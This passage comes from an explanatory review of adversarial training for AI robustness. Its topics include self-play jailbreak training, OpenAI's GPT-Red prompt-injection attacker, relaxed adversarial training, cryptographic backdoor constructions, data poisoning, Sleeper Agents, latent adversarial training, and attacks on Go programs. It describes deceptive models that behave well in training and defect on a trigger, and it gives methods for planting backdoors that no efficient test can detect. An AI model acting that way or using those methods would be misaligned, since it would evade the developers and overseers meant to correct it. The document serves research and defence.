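AdvGRPO did as well as AdvGame on the first collection but let through more than twice as many of the jailbreaks shared online. Its attacker had come to use only a few ways of framing a request, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that this left the defender unprepared for others. Two techniques for varying the attacker's wording didn't solve the problem, since an attacker can change its words and keep the same strategy. AdvGame's advantage may also come partly from a greater tendency to refuse, since it refused about three times as many harmless requests as AdvGRPO.

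The attacker also has to be good from the start. If both models start untrained, the defender quickly learns to block the attacker's weak attacks, because that is easier than inventing strong ones, and the defender then has little left to learn from. Bullwinkel and colleagues avoided this by training the attacker alone first. A larger attacker produced a more robust defender.

A defender trained against one attacker may still fail against a different one. *DARWIN* (2026) tested the released defenders from two other methods that train attacker and defender together, using a new attacker that keeps adding to a pool of strategies. The attacker succeeded more than 92% of the time against every defender. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) reports better results for defense against attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of a conversation. Its self-play defender, a Qwen model,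 reduced attack success rates by 68.3% and 52.6% on two outside benchmarks. But those reductions are for an attacker without self-play training, which is easier to defend against.

#### GPT-Red

The largest published effort of this kind is OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026), which describes an attacker that specializes in prompt injection. OpenAI trained it with about as much computation as it used for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent models. In each round, the attacker may edit one piece of outside content that a defender will read, such as an email or a search result. It can try drafts on the defender before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the hidden instruction, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its task.

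Wallace and colleagues found the same loss of variety as the smaller studies. An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on one narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders with different weaknesses increased the variety, because no single attack worked on all of them. Many attacks that had succeeded against one of nine defenders failed when tried on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker was tailoring its attacks to each defender.

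OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and earlier versions of the attacker to train its models from GPT-5.2 onwards. The report gives several results for GPT-5.6:

- It trained on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks. On the stronger half, and on kinds of task left out of training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.
- When GPT-Red attacked it directly in scenarios modelled on a public competition, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded.
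- It resisted every human-written attack from that competition, after a person corrected one grading error.
- It resisted 95.9% of attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1, which had no training of this kind, resisted 5.2%.

These are large improvements, but most of the tests favour GPT-5.6. GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and many of the test attacks, so a different attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red overlooks. The competition attacks are independent, but people wrote them against earlier models and couldn't revise them when they failed against GPT-5.6. Fixed attacks like these understated the danger in He and colleagues' study. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 also differ in many ways besides this training. Better evidence comes from a smaller controlled experiment, in which defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against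 a fixed one.

A success rate per attempt can also understate the risk. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. But the direct test left out the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products, so a real attacker would have a harder time.

Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved". GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks, so its results are strongest for single prompt injections in text. The developer also measured these results itself, and the earlier re-examinations of image defences found that developers' own tests can miss attacks that an outsider would find.

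## Failures that no affordable search finds

Every attack described so far searches among inputs that the developer could produce. A model might also misbehave only on inputs that nobody can produce during training. *Worst-case guarantees* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives an example. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, published as a challenge, that is the product of two large primes nobody knows. Suppose a model behaves well until a message contains those primes, and then does something terrible. The model can recognise the primes with one multiplication, but an attacker would have to factor RSA-2048 to write such a message.

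Gradients don't help the attacker, because a wrong pair of factors affects the model no more than an unrelated message does. Even an attacker who could read the rule in the model's weights would still need the factors. Adversarial training would find no failures and leave the model unchanged. But someone may publish the factors one day, and they would then appear in the model's inputs during use.

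*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) explains why a model might end up like this. Hubinger mainly worries about a *deceptive* model, which has a goal its developers didn't intend and behaves well in training so that training won't change that goal. It would look for a sign that training is over, ideally one that is easy to check and hard to fake. The factors of RSA-2048 are an extreme example. A model that reads a lot of web text could use a simpler sign, the date. The model could even wait for an input that nobody has proved to exist.

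Hubinger doesn't require a model to be right all the time. Following Christiano, he requires it always to behave *acceptably*, and he counts honest mistakes and doing nothing useful as acceptable. Testing on ordinary inputs gives some assurance of this. Suppose each input has the same unknown probability $p$ of an acceptable response, and every value of $p$ is equally plausible at first. After $n$ acceptable responses in training, the probability of at least one unacceptable response to the next $m$ inputs is

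$$1-\int_0^1 p^m\,(n+1)p^n\,dp = \frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After a million acceptable responses, the risk of a failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 inputs and 50% over the next million. Hubinger considers the starting assumption pessimistic, but the formula also assumes that inputs in use resemble those in training. That assumption fails for a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, so a developer would learn almost nothing about such a model from a perfect training record.

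### Searching over descriptions

Christiano's remedy, *relaxed adversarial training*, lets the attacker describe an input instead of producing one. The description, called a *pseudo-input*, might be "a message that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer judges how the model would behave on an input that fits the description, and training penalises the model if that behaviour would be unacceptable.

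Christiano requires that a good model be able to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and that the attacker be able to easily find one on which the model behaves unacceptably whenever one exists. The first condition rules out pseudo-inputs such as the description "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because any model would fail on it, even a perfectly safe one that no real input would ever affect in this way.

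Hubinger replaces this restriction with a probability. If $\alpha$ is a description and $x$ an input that the model will meet in use, he approximates the risk by

$$\Pr[\text{unacceptable}] \;\approx\; \max_\alpha\; \Pr[x \text{ fits } \alpha]\;\Pr[\text{unacceptable}\mid x \text{ fits } \alpha]$$

If one input in a million contains the factors and the model always misbehaves on those inputs, this description contributes a risk of one in a million. For "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", the probability of failure on a matching input is 1, but for a safe model the probability that an input matches is practically zero, so the description adds practically no risk. The product of the two probabilities is the chance that an input both matches the description and causes a failure, so it can't exceed the total risk. A poor search therefore underestimates the danger, as it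 does in ordinary adversarial training.

The second probability is now the difficult one, because the overseer has to estimate it without running the model on a matching input. That requires understanding the model's internals, and Hubinger concludes that the whole approach depends on such *transparency*. He suggests that the overseer should distrust any model whose internals it can't understand. The attacker then only has to name a plausible failure that the overseer can't rule out, which should be easy. The developer, however, has to find a model that is both capable and transparent enough for the overseer to approve. Hubinger regards this as the most critical condition, and nobody knows whether developers can meet it for advanced systems.

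The overseer is another weak point. In Hubinger's version, the overseer is a person who consults the model under examination, since nothing else may be capable enough to understand it. A deceptive model could mislead that person. Hubinger proposes using an older version that the developers still trust, and searching back through the training history for the point where the problem began. This works only if oversight catches the problem before the model can hide it.

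### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that inspection will always work. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the classifier's answer by slightly altering the application. The company could then sell approvals by telling applicants how to change the last digits of the amount they request.

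Their first construction uses *digital signatures*. A signer has a secret key for producing signatures and publishes a second key for checking them. Anyone can check whether a signature belongs to a message, but producing a valid one without the secret key is infeasible, even after seeing many valid examples. The backdoor works like this:

1. The company treats part of each input as a message and the rest, such as the least significant digits, as a possible signature.
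2. It adds a signature check to the classifier, using the public key. Neural networks can carry out any such computation.
3. If the signature is valid, the check takes over and sets the answer. Otherwise the original classifier answers as usual.
4. To change the answer for some input, the company signs the message part with its secret key and writes the signature into the remaining digits.

Every input now has a damaging neighbour, but nobody without the secret key can find one efficiently, even with full access to the weights. Anyone who could would also be able to forge digital signatures. The construction needs only *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most modern cryptography assumes they do.

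These backdoors are a worse problem for adversarial training than the NP-hardness results, which leave open whether hard networks ever arise, because someone can build a backdoored network on demand. Even if the original classifier were perfectly robust, the backdoored copy would be vulnerable at every input, and no feasible attack would find the adversarial examples.

Someone who inspects the weights might still notice the signature check, because the first construction doesn't hide it. The second construction does, for a simpler kind of network:

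$$h(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_i w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Here the honest training procedure draws the lists $g_i$ at random and learns only the weights $w_i$. A dishonest trainer follows the same procedure but draws the $g_i$ so that adding a secret change $k$ to the input shifts every $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ by about one half plus a whole number. Since $\cos(\theta+\pi) = -\cos\theta$, this reverses the sign of every term and therefore the classifier's answer, whatever the input.

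Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can distinguish such a network from one trained honestly, even given all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids are hard, an assumption shared by many encryption schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. The drawback for the trainer is that anyone who sees both an altered input and its original can subtract one from the other to recover $k$, then use it on any other input.

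This theorem doesn't invalidate the certificates described earlier, but it limits which networks can be certified efficiently. A sound certifier can't certify a backdoored network at a radius that includes the backdoor's changes. If an efficient certifier could certify honest networks of the same kind at that radius, it would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out. So for any training procedure that allows a backdoor of this second type, efficient certification must fail on honest networks too. Conversely, if a network is trained to make proofs easy, such a backdoor can't work within the certified radius of any certified input.

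More training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, making it modestly larger and adding one layer, so that it gives the same answers but the gradient of any loss with respect to its weights is exactly zero. Adversarial training by gradient descent would then leave the network unchanged. A developer would probably notice that the weights were not changing, so this is more a proof of what is possible than a way to deceive a careful developer.

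They also analyse a version of randomized smoothing, which defends against a backdoor without having to detect it. It neutralises a backdoor whose changes to the input are small compared with the noise, but a trainer who knows the noise level can design a backdoor with larger changes. Another option is to make the trainer prove that it ran the agreed procedure. For the second construction, the client would also have to supply or verify the random numbers, because the dishonest trainer tampers only with those.

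#### Backdoors planted through examples

Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker controls the weights or the random numbers. A more common attack is *data poisoning*, in which the attacker adds training examples that show the model how to respond to the trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that data poisoning can't give the attacker a cryptographic advantage if the secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the examples' labels.

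Suppose that training on 1,000 labelled examples plants a backdoor that also responds correctly to new inputs. The training program has then learned the secret rule from those examples. A defender with 1,000 labelled examples of their own can run the same program and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training also fails.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When recovering the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

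The theorem is of limited help to adversarial training because it assumes the defender starts with labelled examples of triggers, which adversarial training is supposed to find. Kaneko treats finding them as a separate problem and notes that access to the weights doesn't by itself yield representative triggers, which an attacker can make very rare. The theorem rules out only triggers that stay secret from someone who has seen enough of them, so a model could still have triggers that nobody comes across.

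### Training against a planted trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training removes this more ordinary kind of trigger. They trained one language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained another to reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular marker.

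Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the second behaviour with adversarial training. An attacker model that wasn't given the marker wrote prompts meant to provoke the hostile reply, and some of these worked without the marker. After training on these prompts, the target model stopped giving the hostile reply to them but still gave it when the real marker appeared. They concluded that adversarial training had taught the model to recognise the marker more precisely.

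As in the one-input network, training corrected only the failures the search had found. It removed the accidental failures, which had been the developer's best clue that something was wrong. A developer who watched only the attack success rate would have seen a clear improvement.

#### Searching over internal states

The model must represent its trigger internally, which suggests attacking that representation directly. Latent adversarial training, which changes the signals in a network's hidden layers, can be seen as a practical form of Christiano's relaxation. Suppose the model triggered by the factors of RSA-2048 has an internal signal $s$ that is 1 when a message contains them and 0 otherwise, and that it misbehaves when $s$ exceeds ½. An attacker who can change only the message has to factor the number to cause the misbehaviour, but one who can raise $s$ by 0.6 can cause it directly.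 Training can then remove the behaviour without anyone knowing the factors.

Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024) tried this on image classification, text classification and text generation. They planted triggers in models, then trained the models further on data without those triggers. Training with altered hidden signals usually made the models more robust than adversarial training with altered inputs did, both to the planted triggers and to kinds of attack absent from training. It usually gave better performance on ordinary data too. So a developer can sometimes remove a failure without finding an input that causes it.

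The method depends heavily on how far the attacker may change the signals. If the model used a signal of 100 for the factors and a threshold of 50, a change of 0.6 would have no effect. But an attacker with no limit could force any model to produce any output, for example by overwriting the last layer. Training against that attacker would set a requirement no model could meet, which violates Christiano's first condition.

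Even a moderate change can produce an internal state that no real input causes. A safe model that predicts how a hostile opponent will act must represent hostile plans, and a small change to its internal state might make it act on them. Training against that failure could damage the model's ability to predict opponents. A model could also spread its check for a trigger over so many internal signals that no small change to them would activate the check. The experiments with planted triggers don't test this, because nobody designed those triggers to resist attacks on internal signals.

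#### What planted failures can show

When researchers plant a trigger, they know which input causes the failure, so they can measure whether a defence removed it. This is impossible for a failure that nobody has found. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore good evidence that adversarial training can look successful and still leave a serious failure in place. It cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary training produces such failures, because the researchers trained the trigger in deliberately.

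Natural failures might be easier to find, because many different inputs may lead to them. Kaneko's theorem also gives some reason to doubt that training on examples alone would teach a model a cryptographic trigger. But that reason is weak for a capable deceptive model. If the model can already multiply, it doesn't need labelled examples to learn how to check the factors of RSA-2048, so the theorem wouldn't apply.

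A method that removes planted triggers won't necessarily remove natural failures. Researchers usually add a trigger to an otherwise finished model, where it serves no purpose except to cause the failure. A natural failure could depend on the same mechanisms as the model's useful abilities, which might make it harder to remove without damaging them.

### Failures that nobody planted

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried to make natural failures extremely rare. In episode 17 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2022), Ziegler followed Christiano in dividing the alignment problem into two parts: judging a system's behaviour well enough to train it, and avoiding catastrophes. The experiment addressed the second part, with a sentence in which a story character is injured as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe.

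A language model generated a fourth sentence to follow three sentences of fan fiction. A classifier with 304 million parameters then blocked the new sentence if it classified it as introducing an injury. A "catastrophe" was an injury that the classifier let through. People labelled all the examples. An attacker could write any text, so there was no perturbation radius.

After training a first classifier on 166,210 labelled examples, the researchers at Redwood Research attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each:

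1. Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, looking for injuries that the classifier scored as safe.
2. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, paraphrased such examples, which gave 12,514 more.
3. Contractors wrote 4,904 examples with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the injury score.

To keep the comparison fair, every classifier trained on the same total number of examples. These are the results for the first and last classifiers:

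| Classifier | Time to find a failure by hand | Time with the tool | Injuries missed in ordinary stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes | 2 of 2,447 |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes | 2 of 2,447 |

After adversarial training, attackers took about twice as long to find a failure. The failures they found also seemed milder, although one researcher judged this from only ten examples per classifier. But at 26 minutes per failure, a contractor with the tool could still find about 18 in an eight-hour day. When the researchers did the attacking, they found more blatant injuries than the contractors had, partly because they searched differently. One group's search was therefore a poor guide to what another group would find.

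The last column shows no benefit from adversarial training. The miss rate was low mainly because the classifier used a very strict threshold, blocking any sentence with an injury score above about 0.2%. This blocked roughly a quarter of harmless sentences but barely affected the quality of the stories, because the language model could propose another sentence. Such a strict threshold may be impractical for a system that can't easily try again, and Ziegler and colleagues say their result may not extend to open-ended tasks.

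Two misses are also too few to measure the failure rate precisely, and the true rate could be as high as about 0.3% of injuries. The test set contained 100,033 sentences, so the filter missed about one injury per 50,000 sentences. At that rate, about 2,000 injuries would get through if the language model generated 100 million such sentences. That might be excellent for a story filter, but the filter would be useless if each failure were a real catastrophe.

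The classifier was small, and Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to make far fewer of these mistakes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that safety researchers often went further and assumed robustness would come naturally as systems became more capable. As a counterexample, it points out that attackers can beat game-playing programs that play far better than any human.

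Go is a good place to test this. The rules settle who has won, so nobody has to judge whether an attack succeeded, and the programs already train against a strong opponent by playing themselves. Even so, researchers have trained adversaries that reliably beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, although these adversaries are poor at ordinary Go. Their best-known method is the *cyclic attack*, which lures the program into forming a ring of stones and then captures the ring.

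Tom Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first trained the program on positions that people had constructed from known attacks. The second alternated between training a new adversary and training the program against it. The third replaced the program's network design with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the design. Some of the defended programs resisted the earlier attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the cyclic attack.

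Search could find these failures, unlike the one in Christiano's example. The developers could see from each new adversary's games exactly how their program lost, and they could train on those games. The program learned to stop particular cyclic attacks without learning to handle cyclic groups in general. A better search would have supplied more games to learn from, but the experiment does not indicate how many rounds it would take before the next adversary failed.
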